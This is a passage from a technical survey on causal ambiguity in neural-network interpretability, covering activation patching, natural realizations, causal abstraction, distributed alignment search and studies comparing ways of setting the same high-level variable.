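Activation patching can produce natural realizations. If a researcher collects prompts, picks one at random from those with z = 2, and copies all the activations that define z into another run, the copied activations are a draw from P(h | z = 2). The activations must all come from the same prompt. For example, taking h1 from a run with (2, 0) and h2 from a run with (0, 2) gives (2, 2), where z is 4. Copying only the part of the activations along one direction does not give a natural realization either, because it combines pieces of two runs. Always using the same replacement word, as Vig and colleagues did with "man", gives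 one realization for each sentence instead of a random draw from all the prompts with a male subject.

Zhu and colleagues also describe a version without random draws. If the underlying variables are independent and the outcome depends on them linearly, raising the total by increasing each variable in proportion to its variance has the same average effect as using natural realizations. In a network, this means adding a steering vector with larger entries for the activations that vary more.

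Some physical systems settle into natural realizations on their own. For example, the molecules in a gas at equilibrium have the same distribution of states whether an experimenter set the volume or only measured it. Overwritten activations don't settle this way, so the experimenter has to choose the distribution.

That distribution also depends on the population. If customers' habits change, the mix that usually goes with a given total changes too, and so does the effect of setting the total naturally. Zhu and colleagues accept this limitation and don't claim that the natural choice is always the best one. For example, a company that starts selling in a new country with similar customers would increase sales of every product by the same percentage, which keeps the average price constant. This intervention is easy to understand, but total sales and revenue will usually look confounded under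 it, because the average price in the records tends to vary with the total.

### Reading and setting in the toy network

The toy network does not meet the theorem's condition, because a affects both h1 and y. We can therefore calculate how much of the disagreement comes from this common cause. Suppose a and b are independent across prompts and normally distributed with mean 0 and equal variance. Then a and b each average 1 among prompts with z = 2.

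Someone who only reads the activations and outputs of these prompts finds an average output of

3 × 1 − 1 + 2 × 1 = 4.

Someone who copies h1 and h2 from a random one of these prompts into a run on a random prompt from the whole collection gets the same average activations, but a now averages 0. The average output is

3 × 1 − 1 + 2 × 0 = 2.

The gap between 4 and 2 is ordinary confounding. Prompts with a high z tend to have a high a, which raises the output through a route that bypasses z. If we delete the term 2 × a from the network, the theorem's condition holds, and reading and natural setting both give 2.

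Deleting that term does not affect the ambiguity. With both activations kept between 0 and 2, the possible results still range from −2 to 6, even though nothing confounds the activations and the output in this network.

The choice of prompts also matters. If a has three times the variance of b, a high z is more often due to a, so among prompts with z = 2, a averages 1.5 and b averages 0.5.

| Prompts | Average (h1, h2) at z = 2 | Reading | Natural setting | Gap |
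|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b vary equally | (1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| a has three times the variance of b | (1.5, 0.5) | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The network and the definition of z are the same in both rows. Natural setting removes the confounding in both, but the effect still doubles from the first row to the second. A researcher who reports "the effect of setting z to 2" therefore also has to report which prompts supplied the activations.

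A statistician might prefer to adjust for a, since it is the known common cause. Among prompts with the same a, z can differ only because h2 does. Substituting h1 = a and h2 = z − a into the network gives

y = 6 × a − z,

so the output falls by 1 for each unit of z. Averaged over all values of a, the adjusted output at z = 2 is −2. Nothing is wrong with this adjustment. Zhu and colleagues prove that adjusting for a high-level variable gives the correct effect for realizations drawn from cases that share its value, as long as that variable accounts for all the confounding, which a does here. But holding a fixed means changing z through h2 alone, as the owner of shop B changed the total through the second product alone.

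Natural setting gives 2 and adjustment gives −2, and neither is confounded by a. If the ambiguity were just confounding by a common cause, two methods that both deal with that cause should agree. Some ways of setting h1 and h2 can also hide the confounding without removing it. In the equal-variance case, setting (h1, h2) to (1.5, 0.5) gives an average output of 4, the same as reading. With some random variation in h1 and an opposite variation in h2, the whole distribution of outputs would match too. Under Zhu and colleagues' definition, there would then be no confounding between z and y, although a still affects both.

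For these reasons, using "confounding" only for common causes is clearer. The term then covers the gap between the reading and the natural setting, but not the spread among settings, which is ambiguity.

The theorem's condition is also hard to meet usefully in a real network. In a transformer, nothing bypasses the complete residual stream at a given layer, across all the words of the prompt, so these activations and the output are unconfounded. But copying all of them from another prompt makes the rest of the run identical to that prompt's run. Setting the activations then gives the same output as reading them because the experimenter has replaced everything. Researchers who copy fewer activations to isolate one variable leave other routes by which the input can affect both those activations and the output.

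### A direct effect that bypasses nothing

Mediation analysis adds a further difficulty because the high-level variable sits between a cause and an outcome. Without the term 2 × a, the toy network's output goes from −2 to 6 when the input changes from a = 0, b = 2 to a = 2, b = 0. All of this change passes through h1 and h2, the only route in the network, but z is 2 for both inputs. If z is the mediator, the indirect effect therefore appears to be zero and the direct effect 8.

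Zhu and colleagues discuss this as a problem with aggregating chains. A cause can affect the outcome through details of the mediator that the aggregate leaves out. The chain from cause to mediator to outcome is valid for aggregates only if the cause and outcome are independent given the mediator's aggregate value. Otherwise, the high-level model needs an extra arrow directly from cause to outcome.

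The same condition determines whether "natural" has one meaning for a mediator. The experimenter could reasonably draw activations from all prompts with z = 2, or only from those that also have the same value of the cause. Zhu and colleagues prove that these two choices have the same downstream effect exactly when the condition holds. A direct effect that bypasses "gender" in a language model could therefore pass through the same activations that the researchers use to read gender.

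### Surgeons and minutes of exercise

Health researchers had to deal with similar cases before anyone patched a language model, and they put them under a different heading. VanderWeele and Hernan (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, consider an operation that any of three surgeons might perform. If Y(1, k) is a patient's outcome after an operation by surgeon k, then "the outcome under surgery" has a definite value for this patient only if

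Y(1, 1) = Y(1, 2) = Y(1, 3).

If the surgeons differ in skill, surgery has multiple versions. VanderWeele and Hernan treat this as a matter of consistency, the assumption that links hypothetical outcomes to recorded ones. They state the assumptions about confounding separately.

A randomized trial shows why the separation is useful. If a coin toss decides who has surgery, nothing confounds surgery and recovery, but the surgeons still differ. The trial correctly estimates the effect of everyone having surgery from the surgeon they would normally be given, compared with no one having it. VanderWeele and Hernan stress that such a result holds only for the current way of assigning versions. A treatment can be better than the control on average even if one rarely used version of the control is better than every version of the treatment.

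Multiple versions of a treatment can still create confounding indirectly. If the treatment is surgery and each surgeon is a version of it, a patient's health plan might influence both whether they have surgery and who operates. The plan is then a confounder because it affects both surgery and recovery, even if it affects recovery only through the choice of surgeon. Researchers who want the overall effect of surgery have to adjust for the plan.

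The decision to operate comes before the choice of surgeon, whereas a network computes its activations first and z is defined from them. VanderWeele and Hernan also cover the second order. Suppose that researchers record how many minutes people exercise per day, then divide them into those who exercise for at least 30 minutes and those who exercise less. If the researchers have adjusted for everything that confounds minutes and health, the usual comparison of the two groups equals the result of a trial that gives each person in one group a number of minutes drawn at random from similar people who exercise for at least 30, and each person in the other group a number drawn at random from similar people who exercise less. Such a random draw is essentially what Zhu and colleagues named a "natural realization" 13 years later.

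They also discuss a rule that leaves active people alone and has everyone else exercise for exactly 30 minutes. This rule resembles the smallest-change rule for activations, and its effect can differ from that of a random draw. The two are different programmes, so nobody in this literature would say that one must be confounded because their results differ.

VanderWeele and Hernan applied the idea to a study of 229 older adults. After adjustment for earlier loneliness, earlier symptoms and other characteristics, those who scored above 35 on a loneliness scale from 20 to 80 later scored 2.44 points higher (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 4.85) on a 60-point scale of depressive symptoms. If the adjustment was sufficient, this difference estimates the result of a trial that assigns people random degrees of loneliness from above or below the cutoff. They concede that nobody could run such a trial,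 and point out that it is hard to know whether one has adjusted for every confounder of an underlying treatment that one cannot identify.

Neural networks are much better subjects in both respects, because researchers know the underlying variables and can run the imaginary trial by patching. The health literature therefore supports the argument that full access removes confounding, but it also makes clear that the trial's result is specific to the distribution of versions the researchers used.

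Mediators can have multiple versions too. *Investigating causal mechanisms in randomised controlled trials* discusses the EXACT trial, which compared a rehabilitation programme with advice alone. The proposed mediator was physical activity, classified as low or high from weekly energy use, and the outcome was leg function. The analysis has to assume that every way of reaching a given activity level has the same effect on leg function. According to the paper, this is at best approximately true. Swimming and hill walking, for instance, could count as the same level of activity but affect leg function differently.

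According to *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, versions of a treatment may differ, as with determinate effects, as long as the differences do not meaningfully change the effect. When they do change it, researchers are comparing different treatments under the same label, as *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* explains. This fairly describes a study that patches in several kinds of "female subject" and reports one number.

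### Why removing confounding does not help

If this ambiguity were confounding, methods designed to remove confounding should reduce it. *Lost in Aggregation* (Tsao, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) examines one such method, instrumental variables. The researcher looks for a variable that affects the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. For example, economists have used people's quarter of birth to estimate the effect of education on wages. The method is popular because it can work even when confounders are unobserved.

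But a year of education can consist of many different things, and the nudge may affect some of them more than others. Suppose that the treatment is the sum of several components, that the nudge moves component j by δj, and that each unit of component j changes the outcome by βj. The method then estimates

(β1 × δ1 + β2 × δ2 + …) / (δ1 + δ2 + …).

In the toy network, the hidden activations h1 and h2 have effects of 3 and −1. A nudge that moves both equally gives an estimate of 1 per unit of z, one that moves only h1 gives 3, and one that moves only h2 gives −1. None of these estimates is confounded. Tsao and colleagues conclude that unless the components' effects satisfy a special condition, the estimate applies only to interventions tuned to the nudge. They consider such interventions implausible in real policy.

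They describe the fault as a violation of "treatment variation irrelevance", VanderWeele's name for the requirement that it should not matter how a treatment is brought about. In their view, every causal claim about an aggregate assumes some distribution over its components, whether or not the researcher states one.

Tsao and colleagues also warn against defining "setting the aggregate to 2" as waiting until it happens to be 2 and then recording the outcome. This, they write, "mistakes a sampling technique for an experimental intervention". Under that definition, the aggregate would appear to have an effect even if its components only shared a cause with the outcome. In the toy network, suppose that the output is just 2 × a, so that h1 and h2 have no influence on it. If a and b vary equally, prompts with z = 2 still have an average output of 2, but overwriting h1 and h2 could not change the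 output of any run.

The warning applies to reading, not to patching with natural realizations. The two are easy to confuse because both start by selecting prompts with z = 2, but patching then writes their activations into a run that has its own value of a. In the last example, the average output after patching would be 0, which is correct because the activations have no effect on the output. Like waiting, natural realizations cannot set a variable to a value that no prompt produces. Tsao and colleagues note that such new values are often the reason for wanting a causal estimate.

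### Can activations confound a variable that they make up?

Under the definition used so far, a confounder of z and y has to cause both. Activation h1 affects y, but it is a part of z, not a cause of it, just as LDL is a part of total cholesterol. So h1 is not a confounder under this definition. Tsao and colleagues make the same distinction. They call the rule that combines components into an aggregate constitutive, not causal, and add that no experiment can break it.

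Such rules fit badly into ordinary causal models. *Phenomenological Causality* gives the example of the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. The four numbers have to add up to 24, so an extra hour of exercise always means an hour less of something else, and no study can separate the health effects of the two. Whether the change counts as an intervention on exercise or on work might, awkwardly, depend on what the person intended.

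Philosophers have debated a closely related question about the mind. In James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation (2003), X causes Y, roughly, if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all variables not on a causal path from X to Y stay fixed. The intervention may affect Y only through X, and it must be statistically independent of any other cause of Y that is not on a path through X. These requirements exclude fat-handed interventions and confounded ones.

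Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, applies the definition to mental states. Suppose that a brain state causes a movement, and that a desire depends on the brain state and cannot change unless it does. The brain state is then a cause of the movement that does not lie on a path from the desire to the movement, so the theory requires holding the brain state fixed while changing the desire, which is impossible. The independence requirement fails too, because anything that changes the desire also changes the brain state. It follows that the desire does not cause the movement.

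The same reasoning would apply to z. With h1 and h2 both held at 0, z must be 0, so nobody can intervene on it in the required sense. The activations would act like a confounder that is impossible to control for, and z would have no direct or indirect effect on y.

This argument is a poor account of the ambiguity because it also applies where there is none. If the output were 3 × h1 + 3 × h2 + 2 × a, every way of setting z to 2 would have the same effect, yet the argument would still rule out z. Baumgartner does not accept the conclusion about mental states, and considers it a question for science whether high-level properties affect lower-level ones. A valid argument that rules out such effects in advance must have a false premise, perhaps Woodward's definition itself or the assumption that mental states are distinct from brain states.

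Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that arguments of this kind rest on a mistaken view of what should be held fixed. In the toy network, it is contradictory to require that z change while h1 and h2 stay the same. If researchers drop that requirement, overwriting h1 and h2 can count as an intervention on z, and the activations no longer count as confounders of it. The debate has continued, and Gebharter (2024) lists ten contributions from 2010 to 2023.

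Woodward's reply is more useful for research on networks because it allows high-level variables to have effects. But it leaves open which changes to the activations an intervention on z may include. Changing (h1, h2) from (0, 0) to (1, −1) raises the output by 4 and leaves z at 0. Changing them to (1, 1) raises the output by 2 and brings z to 2. An experimenter who sets them to (2, 0) in effect makes both changes at once and would credit z with the full increase of 6. Crediting z with only 2 of the 6 assumes that (1, 1) is the default way to set z to 2 and that (1, −1) is an extra change. If (0, 2) is the default instead, z lowers the output by 2, and the extra change needed to reach (2, 0) raises it by 8.

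Finding one way of setting z that changes y may be enough to show that z is a cause of y. But to measure how much of an effect passes through z, as mediation analysis requires, the experimenter still has to choose among the ways of setting z or find a variable for which they all give the same result.

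## Conditions under which the choice of setting does not matter

A defender of high-level mediators can reply that z was a bad choice of variable. Doctors can deal with the ambiguity of total cholesterol by studying LDL and HDL, without concluding that only single molecules have effects. Temperature depends on the motion of many particles, yet an oven at 200 degrees bakes bread in much the same way whichever particles are moving fastest. If a high-level variable has the same effects however it is realized, an experimenter can write in any realization and get the same answer. Full access is then as useful for studying that variable as for studying a single activation.

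This reply is logically sound, but it is still an open question how often a variable that people care about has determinate effects. The theory of causal abstraction, which compares detailed causal models with simpler ones, specifies the conditions under which a variable has such effects.

### Two routes to the same answer

*Causal abstraction* starts with a low-level model, a high-level model and two translations between them. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, the first translation, τ, turns each low-level state into a high-level state, as an alignment map does. The second, ω, turns each low-level intervention into a high-level one. The high-level model is an "exact transformation" of the low-level model if, for every permitted low-level intervention i,

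τ(result of i in the low-level model) = result of ω(i) in the high-level model,

where the results are probability distributions. Someone who heats a gas, follows every particle and then works out the temperature and pressure must get the same answer as someone who reasons about temperature and pressure from the start.

Every high-level intervention must also correspond to at least one low-level intervention, so that it can be carried out. And ω must preserve the order in which interventions build on each other. If removing two light bulbs extends removing one, the same must hold after translation. Total cholesterol fails the main condition because two diets that both translate as "raise total cholesterol" have opposite effects on heart disease.

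Whether a high-level model is an exact transformation of a low-level one can depend on which interventions the modeller permits. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) describes 99 voters in three groups, where members of each group respond in the same way to two campaign advertisements. A high-level model that records only each group's total vote and the winner is an exact transformation of the voter-level model if the only interventions are to run or withhold the advertisements. If someone could also change the third voter's vote directly, it would be unclear which high-level intervention this corresponded to.

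In the toy network, z passes the test under two rules for choosing realizations. If experimenters may only set h1 and h2 to equal values, then with a at 0 the output always equals z. If they may only change h1 and must leave h2 at 0, the output is always 3 × z. The effects differ between the rules, so passing the test does not show that the choice of realization is harmless.

Beckers and Halpern consider exact transformations far too permissive, because a convenient choice of ω or of probability distribution over background conditions can hide real differences between two models. They tighten the definition by first ruling out reliance on a particular distribution and then deriving ω from τ, so the modeller no longer chooses ω.

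Beckers and Halpern's strictest version, constructive abstraction, divides the low-level variables into separate groups, one for each high-level variable, plus an optional group that the high-level model ignores. Every setting of a group that gives the high-level variable the intended value now counts as a way of setting it, so modellers can't leave out settings that don't fit the high-level model. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) calls the set of these settings a "fiber". The toy network's z fails because the output varies within the fiber for z = 2. Beckers and Halpern warn against this mistake of replacing several variables with their sum when settings with the same sum lead to different outcomes.

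### Starting from the effects

One can guarantee that a high-level variable has determinate effects by defining it from the effects of the low-level states. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* puts two low-level states in the same group exactly when setting one gives each outcome the same probability as setting the other. Each group is then one value of the high-level variable.

The paper demonstrates this in a simulated experiment in which 100 neurons respond to images. A horizontal bar makes half of the neurons fire in a joint pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar makes them fire in a 30 Hz rhythm with the same probability. An algorithm given 10,000 images and the responses to them, but no information about bars, recovered the four relevant groups of images: those with a horizontal bar, a vertical bar, both, or neither.

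One manipulation in this system is still ambiguous. An image with a vertical bar produces a pulse with probability 0.8 if it also has a horizontal bar and 0 if it doesn't. Specifying only that an image contains a vertical bar therefore determines the effect on the rhythm but not on the pulse.

For the toy network's output y, the method groups together all pairs with the same value of 3 × h1 − h2. But if the network had a second output, y2 = 3 × h2 − h1, the two outputs together would determine h1 and h2, so no two pairs would have the same effects on both. Every group would then have one member, and the "high-level" variable would just be the full list of activations. The paper acknowledges that its groups may be barely coarser than the states they contain, and that in almost all possible systems no coarser cause has well-defined effects. A language model gives a probability to every token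 in its vocabulary, so researchers who want a manageable variable have to decide which outputs, or which summary of them, they care about.

The choice of summary can also make a variable's effect determinate. When a is 0, the two outputs add up to 2 × h1 + 2 × h2, which is 2 × z, so z has a determinate effect on their sum but not on either output separately. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* relies on the same fact in one of its applications, where the average of several causes has a well-defined effect on the average of several outcomes if each cause has the same total effect, summed over all the outcomes.

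### The linear case

For weighted sums, a short derivation gives the exact condition. Let the high-level variable be

z = w1 × h1 + w2 × h2 + … + wn × hn,

and let the activations contribute

c1 × h1 + c2 × h2 + … + cn × hn

to the output. Now raise h1 by w2 and lower h2 by w1. This leaves z unchanged, because w1 × w2 − w2 × w1 = 0, but it changes the output by

c1 × w2 − c2 × w1.

If the experimenter may use any realization, setting z has a determinate effect only if this quantity is zero for every pair of activations. The two lists of weights must then be proportional, so there is some number b such that c1 = b × w1, c2 = b × w2, and so on. Conversely, if the weights are proportional, the activations contribute exactly b × z, whichever realization the experimenter picks.

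The toy network's z has weights 1 and 1, while the output has weights 3 and −1. The test gives 3 × 1 − (−1) × 1 = 4, so z fails. The variable u = 3 × h1 − h2 passes with b = 1, because the output is u + 2 × a. When a is 0, an experimenter can set u to 6 by setting (h1, h2) to (2, 0), (3, 3) or (0, −6), and y is 6 each time.

Using u also corrects the mediation analysis in which the whole effect of 8 appeared to bypass z. With the term 2 × a deleted, changing the input from a = 0, b = 2 to a = 2, b = 0 raises u from −2 to 6. The indirect effect through u is therefore 8 and the direct effect is 0, as expected when the input can affect the output only through the hidden activations.

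However, u is not very informative. It is the hidden activations' contribution to the output, so their whole effect passes through it by definition. With a single linear output, only multiples of u meet the condition. A probe for "gender" yields weights that predict gender well, but there is no general reason why the rest of the network should combine the activations in the same proportions. In a non-linear network, the relevant activations' whole effect on the output must similarly depend on z alone, though the relationship may be curved.

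The condition is easier to meet when only some changes are permitted, because the two sums then need to stay proportional only for those changes. *A Unified Theory of Scale* proves this for averages over geographical zones. In its example, a zone consists of two equal units. Raising the cause by 1 raises the outcome by 2 in the first unit and has no effect in the second. To lower the zone's average cause by 1, an official can lower the cause by 1 in both units, by 2 in the second only, or by 2 in the first only. The average outcome then falls by 1, 0 or 2 respectively. If only equal changes in both units are permitted, the effect is always 1, the average of the two units' effects. This average is inaccurate for a policy that reaches only one of the units.

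### Nearly determinate effects

A trained network will hardly ever satisfy an exact equality, but it may come close enough. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) measures how far a high-level model's prediction can be from the truth, over all permitted low-level interventions and background conditions. If the worst error is at most α, the high-level model is an approximate abstraction with tolerance α.

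When a is 0 and both hidden activations are between 0 and 2, setting z to 2 in the original toy network gives outputs from −2 to 6, so the best single prediction, 2, can be off by 4. If the output were 3.1 × h1 + 2.9 × h2 + 2 × a instead, it would range from 5.8 to 6.2. A prediction of 6 would then be off by at most 0.2, and few people would worry about which realization the experimenter had used.

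The worst case can be too strict a standard. Beckers and colleagues point out that one could set a room to 70°F by superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but people don't intend this when they turn up a thermostat, and a heater with a fan will probably spread the warmth fairly evenly. They therefore add an intervention distribution, which assigns a probability to each realization of a high-level value, and average the error over that distribution. If every value of h1 between 0 and 2 is equally likely in the original toy network, the expected error of predicting 2 is 2, half the worst case. The distribution makes the average effect well defined, but individual results still vary.

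The size of the error also depends on how researchers measure the distance between high-level states, which Beckers and colleagues leave to the application. *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* objects that modellers must then judge the importance of variables they have only just invented. It also shows that when a model is simplified in stages, the total error can exceed the sum of the errors from each stage if error is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. In its example, two air conditioners affect a room's temperature, and a modeller removes first one influence and then the other. For one intervention, the two steps introduce errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the final model differs from the original by 1.52. The original predicts a temperature above the lowest point on the scale in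 39% of cases, and the final model does so in 0.01%. The same problem could arise when researchers summarize neurons as features and then features as concepts. The paper proposes a different measure, under which the total error can't exceed the sum of the errors from each stage.

### Keeping a variable that loses information

Xia and Bareinboim take another approach to variables that discard information the outcome depends on, which they call lossy representations. They don't treat the high-level model as slightly wrong. They add the lost information to it as an unobserved random variable. Setting the high-level variable to a value then means drawing a low-level value with probability

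P(low-level value | intended high-level value, causes of the variable).

A soft intervention replaces one fixed setting with a specific distribution over settings. It resembles a natural realization, except that the setting drawn also depends on the variable's causes. Xia and Bareinboim prove that if a high-level model is built this way from a low-level model, every high-level causal question has the same answer in both models, provided that interventions are understood as these draws.

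In the insurance example, the insurer affects payment only through the plan it sells. Half of each insurer's plans are expensive and pay out on 90% of claims. The other half are cheap and pay out on 74% of claims at one insurer and 26% at the other, so the overall rates are 82% and 58%.

Suppose an analyst uses "cheap or expensive" as the mediator. Switching insurers doesn't change the share of cheap plans, so the indirect effect is zero and the whole 24-percentage-point difference counts as a direct effect. Xia and Bareinboim therefore add an arrow from the insurer straight to the payment, much as Zhu and colleagues do for aggregated chains, even though the insurer in the example affects the payment only through the plan.

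In the toy network, the rule gives another effect for z. Suppose a is the recorded cause and equals 0. Then h1 must be 0, so the only draw with z = 2 is (0, 2), and the output is −2. When a and b varied equally, drawing from all prompts with z = 2, regardless of a, gave an average of 2. If the recorded causes include the whole input, there is usually nothing to draw from, because the input already fixes both activations. Xia and Bareinboim note that many soft interventions are possible, so the rule removes the ambiguity by convention.

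### Learning the variable and the setting together

Many experiments on neural networks let a search procedure find the variable. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced the best-known procedure, distributed alignment search. It works as follows:

1. Write down a simple algorithm that the network might be following, and choose one of its variables.
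2. Multiply the activation vector h at some layer by a rotation matrix R, which gives new coordinates r = R × h. Reserve the first k coordinates for the variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, the base and the source. In the base run, replace the first k coordinates with those from the source run, keep the others, rotate back and let the network finish.
4. Run the algorithm on the base input, but give its variable the value it has on the source input.
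5. Adjust R by gradient descent so that the network's answers match the algorithm's as often as possible.

The method is usually scored by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a different coordinate system, with some coordinates left over for activity that doesn't matter to the task. The original version needed a manual search for k, and *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduced a version that learns k. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) still describes the method as locating a variable in a small subspace of an activation vector.

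A high score is evidence that the choice of source doesn't matter much. Many source inputs give the variable the same value but differ in other ways. If every swap produces the algorithm's answer, then the choice among sources with the same value didn't affect the answer in the tested pairs.

The rotation also leaves the experimenter no choice of setting, because each set of new coordinates corresponds to exactly one activation vector. But, as with the two shops' total sales, the setting is unique only for a given choice of coordinates. In the toy network, starting from zero, one can use h1 + h2 and h1 − h2 as the new coordinates. (A rotation would also rescale both, which makes no difference here.) Setting the first to 2 and holding the second at 0 gives (1, 1) and an output of 2. One could equally well use h2 as the second coordinate. Setting h1 + h2 to 2 and holding h2 at 0 gives (2, 0)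 and an output of 6.

Restricting the search to rotations excludes the second system because its axes are not at right angles. But whether axes are at right angles depends on the units in which the network stores each activation, and so does which change is smallest.

The search would be unlikely to select z anyway. If the algorithm's variable is the hidden activations' contribution to the output, training would favour the direction (3, −1), because swapping along it transfers the source's whole contribution and swapping along (1, 1) does not. The method therefore favours variables with determinate effects. It is harder to establish whether such a variable represents what its name says. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports perfect alignments for two relations, equality and lexical entailment (whether the meaning of one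 word implies that of another, as "puppy" implies "dog"). However, the representation of entailment could be broken down into representations of the words' identities, while the representation of equality could not.

### How much the map can do by itself

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. *Parasite Features* (2026) defines an alignment map as any learned one-to-one function from activation vectors to new coordinates. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if such a function can be as complicated as it likes. They prove that any algorithm then counts as an abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

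- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- For each possible output, every layer has some activation vector that produces it.
- The steps of the algorithm fit the order of the layers.
- The network gives the right answers on the task.

Roughly, the second assumption means that each layer contains enough information to work out any variable of the algorithm. After a swap, the new coordinates generally correspond to no real input, so the map can produce a perfect match between the network and the algorithm by translating them into whichever activation vector makes the network give the algorithm's answer.

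The theorem shows only that the maps exist in principle, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. In their first task, a small network with three layers of 16 neurons decided almost perfectly whether two pairs of items agree, meaning that both pairs match or neither does. With rotations, accuracy on two candidate algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, as earlier work had found. With flexible non-linear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer. A researcher using only rotations might have concluded that the variables become hard to find late in the network, but the results with flexible maps contradict this.

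With the most flexible map, accuracy passed 80% even in networks with random weights. But for a third algorithm, which copies the first item, accuracy stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the maps still being too small, since the first item seemed to be encoded in the network.

A later experiment used Pythia, a family of open language models, on the task of completing a sentence with the name that appears only once. The algorithm's variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Of the four model sizes tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm to all four. The alignment was perfect at every size when the weights were random, but less accurate in the two smallest models after training.

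The largest model began to learn the task at around training step 3,000, yet an eight-layer map achieved nearly perfect accuracy at every stage, including before training began. A network with random weights cannot do the task, so it has no skill that a variable could explain. If an experimenter "set the word order" in that network, the answer would still change as predicted, but the trained map would be the cause.

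### Several explanations with perfect scores

Disagreement can also arise without flexible maps. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check exhaustively. The first had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". The researchers tested two algorithms against the network, assigning the intermediate variables to sets of neurons without any rotation. They found 159 assignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

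A search in the opposite direction looked first for circuits that compute XOR alone, then for logical descriptions of the neurons in each. It found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 descriptions each, or 45,543 descriptions in total. These descriptions are weaker evidence here than the 159 assignments, because they only had to fit the activations observed in a circuit, whereas the assignments had to predict the results of interventions.

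As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect assignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Méloux and colleagues could not search larger networks in full, but they found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of one that told handwritten zeros from ones. These networks are tiny compared with language models, and the researchers leave open whether the problem persists at that scale. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats the non-uniqueness of alignment maps between a detailed model and a simple one as a general fact.

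Some of this multiplicity is harmless for mediation analysis. If two assignments for the same algorithm both have perfect accuracy, the network gives the same answers after either kind of swap, so the indirect effects on the answer are the same even if the neurons differ. The probabilities behind the answers could still differ. The problem is more serious when different algorithms have perfect accuracy on the same network, because one analyst could report that the effect of B passes through "A or B" and another that it passes through "B without A".

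### Restricting the maps and testing them elsewhere

The obvious response to Sutter and colleagues is to return to simple maps, and their own results give this some support. In the largest Pythia model, rotations approached perfect accuracy only after full training, roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, and simpler non-linear maps also became sufficient as training progressed. The complexity of the map an analysis needs may therefore reveal something about the network. But restricting the search to rotations assumes that networks store information along straight directions, and there is evidence that they store some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade accuracy against simplicity. Researchers who used probes had the same argument years earlier and did not settle whether a complex probe finds information or learns the task itself.

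Requiring simple maps would not remove the competing explanations of the XOR network either, since those needed no rotation. Méloux and colleagues doubt that preferring the smallest explanation would help, because it would mean rejecting an entirely different account for using one extra neuron. They had more success with adding tasks, as the number of valid explanations fell significantly when they trained a network to compute several logical functions at once, up to about four. This fits the linear condition, under which a variable can have a determinate effect on one output but not on another.

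On a pragmatic view, an explanation only needs to predict and control behaviour and does not have to be the only one that does so. Physicists, after all, use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe the same motions in different terms. This view is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a model, but harder to defend for someone who reports what share of an effect passes through "gender", because that claim is about one particular variable.

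Testing on new inputs is more promising. Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect map in their theorem as an extreme case of overfitting, because it requires complete knowledge of the network and its activations and might not be learnable from limited data or work on other inputs. Yet the maps they trained scored high on held-out pairs of inputs, even in networks with random weights. Those pairs had the same structure as the training pairs, so a more demanding test would use other kinds of sentences, or other ways of giving the variable the same value.

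## Experiments that set the same variable in different ways

Several studies of real models have tried other ways of setting a variable to the same or nearly the same value. If the results agree, researchers can reasonably talk about the effect of "politeness" without listing every activation they overwrote. If the results differ, it matters whether they differ in the size of the effect, its sign, or the component that carries it.

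### Noise or another name

*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) was an early comparison of two ways of corrupting a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". One adds random noise to the landmark's name, as early work on factual recall did, and the other replaces the name with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum". The experimenter then restores one component's activations from the uncorrupted run and measures how far the right answer recovers.

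The restored activations are identical under both methods, so only the rest of the run differs. Both corruptions remove the Eiffel Tower from the input, but many activation settings would do that. Replacement puts another landmark in its place, while noise produces vectors that represent no word.

Zhang and Nanda first tested GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, on 145 pairs of factual prompts. They restored the MLP layers at the last word of the landmark's name, five neighbouring layers at a time. Earlier researchers had used noise and found a clear peak around layer 16, which they took as evidence that the model recalls facts in its early and middle layers. Zhang and Nanda found no clear peak there with replacement. The peak was two to five times higher with noise than with replacement, depending on how many layers they restored together. But on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with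 6 billion parameters, the effects were more concentrated with replacement.

They then tested GPT-2 small on completing a sentence with the name that appears only once. They corrupted the second mention of the repeated name in 500 prompts, restored one attention head at a time, and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured the probability of the right name, the two methods detected different numbers of heads in four of the five classes they examined, but in only one class when they measured the difference between the scores of the right and wrong names.

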